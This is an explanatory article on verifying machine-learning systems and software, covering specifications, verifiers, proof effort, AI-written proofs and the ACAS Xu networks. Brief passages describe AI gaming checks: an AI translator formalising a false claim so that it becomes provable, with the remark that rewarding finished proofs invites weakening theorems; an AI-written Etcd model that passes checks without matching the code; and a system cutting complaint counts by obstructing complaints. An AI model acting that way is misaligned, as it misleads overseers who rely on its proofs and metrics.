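# Verifying that a trained machine-learning system behaves as designed

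## What is being verified, and what would count as proof?

Verifying a machine-learning system means establishing that it meets a stated requirement when its behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The subject combines program verification, the mathematical study of whether software does what it should, with machine learning, which fits adjustable formulas to examples. These two branches of computing had little contact until recently. The main tool of machine learning today is the neural network, the kind of formula behind image recognition, translation and chatbots.

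Neural networks and program verification both go back to Alan Turing, according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021). In 1948 Turing described "unorganized machines", simple ancestors of neural networks that could learn. A year later he proved that a small program for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. He did this by proving a fact about each instruction and then combining the facts. People still prove programs correct in much the same way. Attempts to verify neural networks began in the early 2000s, mostly for avionics, according to *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018). Interest grew sharply in the mid-2010s, after researchers found that minimal changes to an input could make an otherwise good network give a wrong answer.

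Turing had the large advantage of knowing exactly what his program had to match. The factorial has a mathematical definition, but nobody has such a definition of "recognises a cat".

### Verification, validation and testing

The software engineer Barry Boehm described verification as answering "Am I building the product right?" and validation as answering "Am I building the right product?", as quoted in Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing*. A draft aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, makes the same distinction. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, validation under the standard checks that the requirements are correct, complete and suitable, while verification checks that the datasets and the trained model meet them.

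A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Verification compares the system with the specification; validation compares the specification with what people actually need. A system can pass verification perfectly and still be the wrong system. (The "validation data" of machine-learning practice is something else: examples that developers hold back from training in order to compare versions of a model.)

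Testing, which means running the system on chosen inputs and looking at the answers, is one way to gather evidence for verification. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* accepts either tests or analysis of the learned algorithm itself, and it requires test data that the system did not learn from. Formal verification is more demanding because it requires a mathematical proof that the system meets the specification for every input the specification covers, including those nobody will ever try.

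### How a network computes an answer

A neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers and returns another list. It consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common choice is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A ReLU layer with weights W and constants b turns the previous layer's output z into ReLU(Wz + b).

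A single pass through an ordinary network of this sort contains no open-ended loops, so it always finishes. Verifying it therefore doesn't require a separate proof that it stops, which Turing had to give for his program.

A network small enough to work out by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

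The first hidden unit has weights 1 and 1, the second has weights 1 and −1, and the output has weights 1 and 1. The constants are all 0. The hidden layer is the same as the first layer of the running example that Kwiatkowska and Zhang's *When to Trust AI* uses to demonstrate verification methods.

With x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.25, the sum is 0.75 and the difference is 0.25. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and y = 1. With x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 1, the sum is 0.5, but the difference is −1.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so y = 0.5. Both units are on for the first input, but only h1 is on for the second. An input's activation pattern is the record of which units are on for that input, and this network has four such patterns.

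| h1 | h2 | Condition | Example (x1, x2) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | (0.5, 0.25) | 1 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | (−0.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | (0.25, −0.75) | 1 |
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | (−0.5, 0.25) | 0 |

The patterns are the network's version of the branches in an ordinary program. One way aviation engineers judge a set of tests is by how much of the code it exercises. This measure is weak for neural networks because, as Bezzecchi and his co-authors point out, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Here, the input (0.5, 0.25) runs every line of the arithmetic but exercises only one of the four patterns.

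### What a proof would have to settle

Here is a question about the tiny network: is y ever above 2.5?

The question can be written as a specification in Albarghouthi's two-part format. The precondition, which describes the allowed inputs, is that x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1. The postcondition, which describes what must then be true of the output, is that y is at most 2.5. None of the four inputs in the table gives a y above 1. This is weak evidence that the specification holds, but not proof, because there are infinitely many other allowed inputs.

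A single counterexample, an allowed input on which the system violates the specification, is enough to show that the system doesn't meet it. Albarghouthi gives an example using an even simpler function, which adds 1 to its input. The specification allows any input up to 0.1 and requires an output of at most 1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, so the function violates the specification. Showing that the tiny network has no counterexample requires an argument that covers the whole square at once.

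A verifier is a program that checks whether a network meets a specification. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) sorts a verifier's possible answers into "holds", "violated" and "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Most of the difficulty lies in being sound while answering "unknown" rarely enough to be useful.

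Papers differ on what makes a verifier "complete". *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a complete verifier to produce a proof or a counterexample in finite time, which matches the meaning above. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, require only that the verifier answer "true" whenever the property is true. As they note, a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete by that definition, even though it has not proved the property.

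Counterexamples and proofs also differ in how much trust they require. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but trusting a "holds" result means trusting the verifier, which may have bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a collection of test cases for catching such bugs, notes that when one verifier reports that a property holds and no other tool can find a counterexample, there is no ready way to tell whether the result is right.

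The best remedy so far is a formal proof, which is written in a strict logical language so that a machine can check every step. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, used Lean, a system in which people write programs, theorems and proofs in one language. A small separate program checks the finished proof, however it was produced, so nobody has to understand the proof to trust it. People must still trust the checker, the axioms and the statement of the theorem. The statement deserves the most attention, because the checker will accept a valid proof even if the theorem states the wrong property.

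### Where the weights come from

The weights of the tiny network are round numbers picked by hand. In a real network they come from training, which starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. At each step, the training code computes the gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

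Suppose the training data contained the input (0.5, 0.25) with a desired output of 0.8. The tiny network outputs 1, so the squared-error loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The gradient for the weight that connects x1 to h1 is 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, that weight drops from 1 to 0.98, which alone lowers the output from 1 to 0.99. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights this way.

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* trains and runs a miniature language model in one short Python file. The code sets the model's weights, about 4,000 of them, at random and then adjusts them over 1,000 training steps. Each step uses one name from a list, and the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the letter that actually comes next. The trained model then produces 20 invented names, although nothing in the file describes what a name looks like. Readers who adapted the program to other data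 got one model that writes stories in emoji and another that writes melodies.

### Training code and trained weights

Verification can apply to the program that does the training or to the weights it produces, and the two are easily confused. A proof about the training program does not by itself establish anything about how the trained network behaves.

Certigrad, a training system built by Selsam and his co-authors, shows the difference. They proved in Lean that its gradients are correct, meaning that the computed gradient equals the true one on average, since some steps of the calculation involve chance. This is valuable because gradient errors are hard to find by testing, as noisy data or a poor choice of model can produce the same symptoms. The method catches these errors at the proof stage. In one of their illustrations, a programmer writes 1/(1 + eˣ) for the derivative of a certain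 function, and the attempted proof then requires showing that 1/(1 + eˣ) equals eˣ/(1 + eˣ). The two are not equal, and the second expression is the correct derivative.

Certigrad's theorem holds whatever the data. If every 3 in a set of handwritten digits were labelled as an 8, each gradient would still be correct, and training would push the network towards classifying 3s as 8s. A theorem about the trained network has to refer to its final weights, or at least assume something about the data.

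Aviation regulators have built this separation into their procedures. EASA (2021), the European Union's aviation safety agency, worked with the company Daedalean on a development process that verifies the learning process in one step and the resulting model in another. Their report, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), contrasts machine learning, where "the whole training process influences the output", with compiling ordinary software into a binary. EASA prefers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the fixed model used in flight. The American regulator, the FAA, has complained that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they deploy.

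Even a valid proof about a network's trained weights may not apply to the computation that the deployed system runs. A proof usually treats the network as a formula over exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds at every step, and its results can depend on the order in which it adds. Szász and colleagues argue that the deployed network is therefore a different mathematical object from the one that verifiers analyse. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) adds more ordinary errors, such as an export tool that alters the model on its way to the verifier. To avoid such mismatches, TorchLean defines the network once, inside Lean, and uses that definition to run the network, compute its gradients and check proofs about it. The proofs still do not cover the fast graphics-card routines that do much of the computation in practice, and TorchLean marks these routines as outside the proofs.

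### Three senses of "behaves as designed"

"As designed" has a fairly settled meaning for a hand-written program, because somebody wrote the design. For a trained network, it can mean that the network fits its training objective, meets a written requirement, or does what its makers wanted.

A hypothetical aircraft system shows how a training objective, a written requirement and the makers' intent can differ. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report sponsored by the FAA, describes cameras that photograph the runway after touchdown. A network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points, and the flight management system steers accordingly. The network fits its training objective if its estimates agree closely, on average, with the labels on the training pictures. It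 meets a written requirement if, for example, its estimate of the distance is never off by more than half a metre in the conditions the requirement names. It does what its makers wanted if the aircraft rolls straight down the runway and nobody is hurt.

A network can fit its objective and still break the requirement, because its average error can be low even when a few errors are enormous. A network that answers 0 to every input would satisfy "y is never above 2.5" but be worthless. The requirement itself can also be wrong. If half a metre turns out to be too loose at high speed, checking the network against that limit won't help. Paul and colleagues add that analysing a model in isolation is not enough for safety-critical use, since the danger depends on what the rest of the aircraft does with the model's output.

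Formal verification checks a system only against its written requirements. Validation checks whether those requirements capture what the makers wanted. Paul and colleagues use a scheme that separates the two under the names Correctness and Intent. The FAA and NASA are considering this scheme as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit. It also includes a property called Innocuity, which requires that whatever the product contains beyond its intended behaviour do no unacceptable harm. In ordinary software, an engineer can look for code that does not correspond to any requirement. The weights of a network are much harder to trace back to requirements, so it is hard even to say which part of a trained network is surplus.

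## How is conventional software verified despite its enormous state space?

Ordinary programs also have too many possible cases to check one at a time, but engineers have proved some programs correct for every input because a proof can cover many cases at once.

### Why the number of states explodes

A program's state consists of the values it has stored and the point it has reached in its instructions. Its state space is the set of all the states it can be in. Two variables that can each be on or off have four possible combinations, three have eight, and n have 2ⁿ. Three hundred have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists call this exponential growth the state-space explosion.

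Model checking is the most direct way to verify a system with finitely many states. The model checker, a program, begins with the starting states, finds every state that can follow in one step, then every state that can follow those, and continues until it finds no new ones. It checks each state against the specification. If a state violates it, the steps that led there form a counterexample. If none does, the search proves that the system meets the specification, because it has covered every state the system can reach.

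Suppose n computers in a ring share a printer, and only the computer that holds a "token" may print. Each computer has one variable recording whether it holds the token. The first computer starts with the token, and the holder can pass it to its neighbour. The specification is that two computers never hold the token at once. The variables have 2ⁿ combinations, but the model checker reaches only n of them, so it can easily check a ring of 300 computers. If each computer also has a variable recording whether a document is waiting, which can change at any time, the number of reachable states rises to n × 2ⁿ. With 300 computers, that is far too many to search, even though the waiting documents don't affect whether two computers can hold the token at once.

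### Four ways to avoid listing every state

Symbolic model checkers use a formula to describe a whole set of states. In the printer example, "Exactly one computer holds the token" describes all n × 2ⁿ reachable states without mentioning the documents. The checker works out what a step does to the formula instead of what it does to each state. Passing the token keeps the formula true, and the checker establishes this for all the states at once. The method breaks down when the formulas become enormous, which happens with one common way of writing them when the circuit being checked multiplies large numbers.

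Abstraction replaces the program with a simpler one that ignores some details. The simpler program must allow everything the real one can do, and it usually allows more. If it never violates the specification, neither does the real program, but any violation it does show may be a false alarm.

One example is a program that locks a file and notes its version number. It then either saves a change, which unlocks the file and raises the version number by 1, or does nothing. If the version number now differs from the one it noted, the program goes back to the start. Otherwise it unlocks the file and finishes. The specification is that the program never locks a file that is already locked.

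A first abstraction might track only whether the file is locked. This simplified program can lock the file, save nothing, return to the start and lock the file again, which is a violation. The verifier then tries the same steps on the real program. Saving nothing leaves the version number unchanged, so the real program would have finished, and the alarm is false. The verifier therefore also tracks whether the current version number equals the noted one. The simplified program can now return to the start only after a save, when the file is unlocked, and the proof succeeds. The abstraction has four combinations of two yes-or-no facts, in place of the 2¹²⁸ combinations of two 64-bit version numbers.

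Modular proof verifies each part of a program separately. Ten procedures run in sequence, each with 100 possible paths, have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ combined paths. Instead of checking them all, an engineer can prove that each procedure guarantees its postcondition whenever its precondition holds, then rely only on those conditions when reasoning about the code that uses it. That leaves 10 × 100 = 1,000 paths to check. The proof of CompCert, a program that translates the programming language C into machine instructions, takes a similar approach. It shows that each construct in the language translates correctly, then extends the result to whole programs (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026).

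Loops need another idea, because a loop may run any number of times. A loop invariant is a fact that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. Consider a program that computes the factorial of n, as Turing's did. It starts with k = 0 and r = 1. Each pass raises k by 1 and multiplies r by the new k, and the loop stops when k reaches n. The invariant is r = k!. It holds at the start because 0! = 1. If it holds before a pass, then afterwards r equals k! × (k + 1), which is the factorial of the new k. So when the loop stops, r = n!, whatever n was. (On a real computer, the engineer must also show that r never outgrows the space reserved for it.)

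Checking an invariant is usually easier than finding one. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, passes much of the reasoning to automatic solvers. But according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), programmers often have to supply the invariants themselves, and most have never learned the logic this requires. Dafny's developers responded with a tool that uses a language model to suggest the missing facts.

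### Proving an adder correct for 2¹²⁸ inputs

A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Testing all of them at a billion per second would take about 10²² years, but a half-page proof can show that the circuit works for every input.

The circuit adds the way children learn to, one column at a time from the right, carrying when necessary. It has 64 identical stages. Each stage takes one bit from each number and the carry from the previous stage, and it produces one bit of the answer and a new carry. Only the number of 1s among the three incoming bits matters, so there are four cases to check:

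| 1s coming in | Answer bit | New carry | Answer bit + 2 × new carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The first and last columns agree in every row. If a stage receives bits a and b and carry c, and produces answer bit s and carry c′, then a + b + c = s + 2c′.

The rest is induction, which means proving that a claim holds at the start and that each step carries it to the next. Let Aₖ, Bₖ and Sₖ be the numbers formed by the last k bits of the two inputs and the answer, and let cₖ be the carry after k stages. The claim is:

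Aₖ + Bₖ = Sₖ + 2ᵏcₖ

Before the first stage everything is 0, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds after k stages. The next stage brings in bits a and b, which are worth 2ᵏa and 2ᵏb because of their position, so the new total is Sₖ + 2ᵏ(a + b + cₖ). By the table, this equals Sₖ + 2ᵏ(s + 2cₖ₊₁), which is Sₖ₊₁ + 2ᵏ⁺¹cₖ₊₁, the claim for k + 1 stages. After 64 steps the claim covers all 2¹²⁸ inputs, and the same argument would work for a million bits.

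Suppose somebody has rigged the adder to give a wrong answer for one pair of numbers. A billion random tests would have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of including that pair. But the proof would fail, because some part of the circuit would no longer follow the table.

So a large state space does not by itself prevent verification. The adder is easy to verify because it repeats one small part and each stage passes only a single bit to the next. A list of 2¹²⁸ unrelated answers would have no such pattern, so checking it would mean looking at every entry.

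### No verifier can handle every program

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a program H could do this. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if the program stops, and stops if it doesn't. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

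Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends the result about halting to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or that none do. For example, if a program prints nothing, adding a last line that prints "done" makes it print "done" exactly when the original program stops. A verifier that could always tell whether a program ever prints "done" could therefore also tell whether the original program stops. Verifying arbitrary programs is thus undecidable, meaning no single method can give the right answer every time.

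Strictly, these theorems apply to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a model checker could in principle try them all, but one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion states, which is far too many to check in practice.

In practice, engineers avoid the problem because they only need a proof about one program, not a verifier that works for every program, and they can write that program so that it can be verified. For example, a Dafny programmer can attach a "decreases clause" to a loop, naming a quantity that falls with every pass and can't go below zero, such as the number of items left to process. A loop with such a quantity must eventually stop. If the verifier can't confirm that the quantity meets these conditions, the programmer can rewrite the loop.

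### What a proof used to cost

The usual benchmark for the effort of verification is seL4, a small kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls access to memory and hardware. According to Tolmach and Klaus of the verification firm Runtime Verification, seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input. The work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and 435 lines of verified code per person-year. CompCert needed less proof per line of code, but its proofs are still eight times as long as the program, according to *Dafny*.

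Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change these economics. Language models sometimes produce confident nonsense, but this matters much less in a proof than in most kinds of writing, because the checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again. Kleppmann also expected AI to increase the demand for proofs, since a proof could replace human review of AI-written code.

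### The AI-written proofs of 2026

Less than a year later, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied the idea to software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), which is 900 times the length of seL4's.

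The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of a library. The researchers turned each test's expected outcome into a specification that the program must exit normally for any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote proofs, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 entry points. Each proof covers more than 2 to the power of 500 million inputs, and fuzzing could try only a tiny fraction of them.

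During this work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a flaw in libexpat, a library for reading a common data format, where certain inputs could trigger a write past the end of the memory set aside for them.

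The proofs cover only programs compiled for RISC-V, one family of processors, so they don't directly apply to the same library compiled for a different chip. They also assume a single thread of execution, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. OpenNET lists threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, and hardware faults as risks outside the proofs. "Does not crash" is also a much weaker property than the one proved for seL4, because a library that exited normally but always gave the wrong answer could satisfy it. Comparing proof lengths therefore makes the new work look somewhat more impressive than it is, although the drop in human effort is real.

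Claude also proved some stronger properties. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its format, which already contained the full requirement.

Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to individual machine instructions. The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole code library. They give its length as over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million.

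### What these successes rely on

A proof covers only the code included in it. A post on kirancodes.me describes a crash in lean-zip, a zip library whose compression and decompression code is verified. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes long made the program try to reserve that much memory. The bug was in the code that reads the archive's structure, which the proofs did not cover.

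When an AI writes the mathematical model of a program, the model may not match the program. Tolmach and Klaus describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a data-storage system. Claude's model passed every check, but it was essentially a textbook description of the method Etcd uses and had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Anthropic and Theorem reduced this risk by working on the compiled programs themselves. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy the functions of the main Python interpreter into Lean, then tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. They had to start from the code because Python has no precise written definition. By November 2026, the project had covered 16% of the interpreter and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash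 Python or corrupt its memory.

A valid proof can also prove the wrong theorem. In an example that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI translator received the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The translator wrote the claim in Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Rewarding an AI for finished proofs gives it an incentive to weaken theorems in this way.

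All these proofs also depend on how programmers structured the software. Programmers divided the libraries into functions with separate jobs and wrote loops that move through data in an orderly way. A proof can follow that structure, but no one arranged a trained network's activation patterns to make a proof easier.

The other requirement is a property that somebody can state. "Exits normally" means the same thing for a program that reads documents and one that decodes images, so Anthropic and Theorem could use it for all 239 entry points. Most of what people want from software is specific to the program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break a program's implicit rules. (An oracle is a procedure that decides whether a given output is acceptable.) For example, an online shop may apply the same discount twice without producing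 an error. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, and a proof can't rule them out until somebody has worked out the rule and written it down.

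## What would a trained network be checked against?

Developers often use machine learning because nobody can write down the rule for a task. *Formal Verification of Machine Learning* (Urban, 2024) gives object recognition and speech recognition as examples of tasks that are difficult or impossible to program explicitly. The same difficulty usually prevents engineers from writing a specification.

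### Why nobody can define a pedestrian

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a car's camera network recognises every pedestrian. The postcondition, that the network outputs "pedestrian", is easy to state. The precondition, that the picture shows a pedestrian, is harder because the engineer has to express it as a condition on the numbers the network receives. A colour picture of one million pixels is three million numbers. Nobody knows a formula that picks out the combinations that show a pedestrian, and a car that had one probably wouldn't need the network. The formula would have to include a pedestrian in a wheelchair or half hidden by a van, but exclude one on a poster.

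Some tasks are much easier to specify than to perform. A sorting program must return the same items it was given, in order, and someone can state that requirement without knowing how to sort. Nobody has found a similarly simple specification for detecting pedestrians in pictures. The closest thing to one is a set of labelled pictures, which gives the right answer only for those pictures.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. This is even harder to check than whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, which people mostly agree on and can judge from the photograph alone. People disagree about borderline cases of harm, and whether advice does harm can depend on facts that aren't in the conversation, such as what the user does next. The requirement could instead be that the chatbot never give advice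 it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network.

A measurable stand-in for the intended behavior may not be good enough. If a company counts complaints, for example, the easiest way for a system to reduce the count may be to make complaining difficult. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system it governs is good at planning.

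### Properties that need no definition

Researchers therefore verify properties that a good network ought to have and that they can state without defining a pedestrian. The most common is local robustness, which means that no small change to one given input changes the network's answer. For an input x and a maximum change δ, the property is:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ, label(x′) = label(x)

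The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. For a picture, the formula covers every copy in which no pixel value has changed by more than δ.

For example, suppose the tiny network with two inputs answers "high" if y is above 0.75 and "low" otherwise. At (0.5, 0.25), y is 1, so the answer is "high". If δ is 0.1, x1 stays between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.15 and 0.35. Both hidden units stay on, so y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which is at least 0.8. The answer is therefore always "high", and the network is robust at this point. If δ is 0.2, the allowed inputs include (0.3, 0.05), where y is 0.6 and the answer is "low".

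The formula doesn't include the correct answer. If the right answer around (0.5, 0.25) is "low", the proof for δ = 0.1 is still valid, but it proves that the network is wrong throughout that square. Likewise, a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp-post may provably make the same mistake on every slightly altered copy of the picture. Starting from pictures with known labels helps, but then a person has supplied the correct answer, and the proof only extends it to nearly identical pictures. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can put it outside the range the proof covers, because pixels along sharp edges change a lot.

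A useful network also cannot be locally robust everywhere. A picture of a pedestrian can be changed into one of an empty road in steps smaller than δ. If the network were robust at every picture along the way, its output would stay the same at each step, so it would classify the pedestrian and the empty road the same way.

*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early network verifier, describes a global version that avoids this problem. It requires the network's scores, rather than its final answer, to change by at most a set amount whenever the input changes by at most δ. The verifier could prove this only for small networks. The paper also reports tests of local robustness at five inputs to a network for avoiding aircraft collisions. At one input, a change of 0.05 could alter the answer, while at another even a change of 0.1 could not. No single δ suits every input, so somebody has to decide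 how much robustness is enough at each one.

Monotonicity means that raising one input, with the others held fixed, never lowers the output. A lender might require that a higher income never reduce an applicant's credit score. The tiny network is monotone in x1, because raising x1 raises the sum entering each hidden unit, and ReLU's output never falls when its input rises. It is not monotone in x2, since raising x2 from −1 to 0 when x1 is −0.5 lowers y from 0.5 to 0. A proof of monotonicity does not show that any particular score is right, because a network that gives every applicant the same score is also monotone.

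An input-output range, such as "y is never above 2.5", can rule out absurd outputs, like a steering command beyond what the wheels can do. But an output within the range can still be wrong, such as a command to steer left instead of right.

Agreement with a reference is more demanding. If R is a trusted program or table, the property is that |N(x) − R(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in some region, where N is the network and ε is the largest tolerable difference. The reference supplies an answer for each input it covers, but the network may copy its mistakes, and inputs outside its coverage remain unchecked. Most learned systems, such as pedestrian detectors, have no such reference. Surrogate models do, because each can be compared with the model it stands in for. *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (Urban, 2024) lists surrogates among the uses of machine learning in high-stakes settings.

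### ACAS Xu, a favourable case

The networks trained for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, can be checked against a table. The system's developers computed this table in advance, and it matches each situation to an instruction. It takes up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. According to *Reluplex*, the networks need less than 3 MB in total.

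Each network takes five numbers and scores five instructions: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the instruction with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The previous instruction and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use.

Because every input has a plain physical meaning, an engineer can state what the networks should do. *Reluplex* defines ten properties. The third concerns another aircraft that is directly ahead and approaching, and its precondition is:

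| Input | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft, relative to own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians, or within about 3.4° of straight ahead |
| Heading of the other aircraft, relative to own heading | at least 3.10 radians, or almost exactly opposite |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Speed of the other aircraft | at least 960 feet per second |

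The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. The researchers proved this for 42 networks. They left out the three networks that handle cases where the previous instruction was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another 60 seconds.

The aircraft are approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than a second apart. The proof guarantees only that the network will not give an all-clear in this situation. It does not establish which way the network will turn the aircraft, or whether any turn could still help.

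The second property is that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The verifier found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous instruction, and the researchers later decided that this made the behaviour acceptable, so the fault was in the specification. A counterexample to the eighth property exposed a disagreement between a network and the table, which the researchers planned to fix by retraining. The verifier ran out of time on the seventh property, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large and covers every direction and all distances up to 60,760 feet.

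None of the ten properties requires the instruction to be right in every situation. Even matching the table perfectly would not prove that aircraft stay apart, because the developers derived the table from a mathematical model of encounters, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. If real aircraft behave differently from the model, a network that matches the table could still give bad instructions.

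### Specifying what happens in the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", an approach that makes a model of the world an explicit part of the proof. It has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to. They argue that without a world model, a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, whereas safety usually depends on the effects of those outputs.

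For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of rules about collisions and lawful driving, and the world model would cover the road, the weather, other drivers and the rest of the car. The proposal also extends to medical advice, DNA synthesis and interventions in the climate.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, which means about 80% of the risk would remain even if the software were perfect.

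The modelling problem is even worse in biology. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating the body would also require detailed measurements of its starting state. Dickson adds that a buyer with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser would still have to check whether their machine is the one the proof describes.

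Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a proof relative to a world model leaves the problem unsolved and has only "moved it around a bit", because somebody must now show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spend that time on threat modelling, or working out directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

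### How the proponents answer

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets outsiders see and challenge them. This is a good answer to the objection that the method rests on assumptions, but Hatfield-Dodds questions whether expressing them mathematically is worth the effort. It has been worth it for aircraft encounters, but nobody has produced a comparable model of what people do with a chatbot's advice.

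They also say that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, this lower bound falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. Keeping it at 99% would require an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step, which would have to be established by observation because the proof assumes it.

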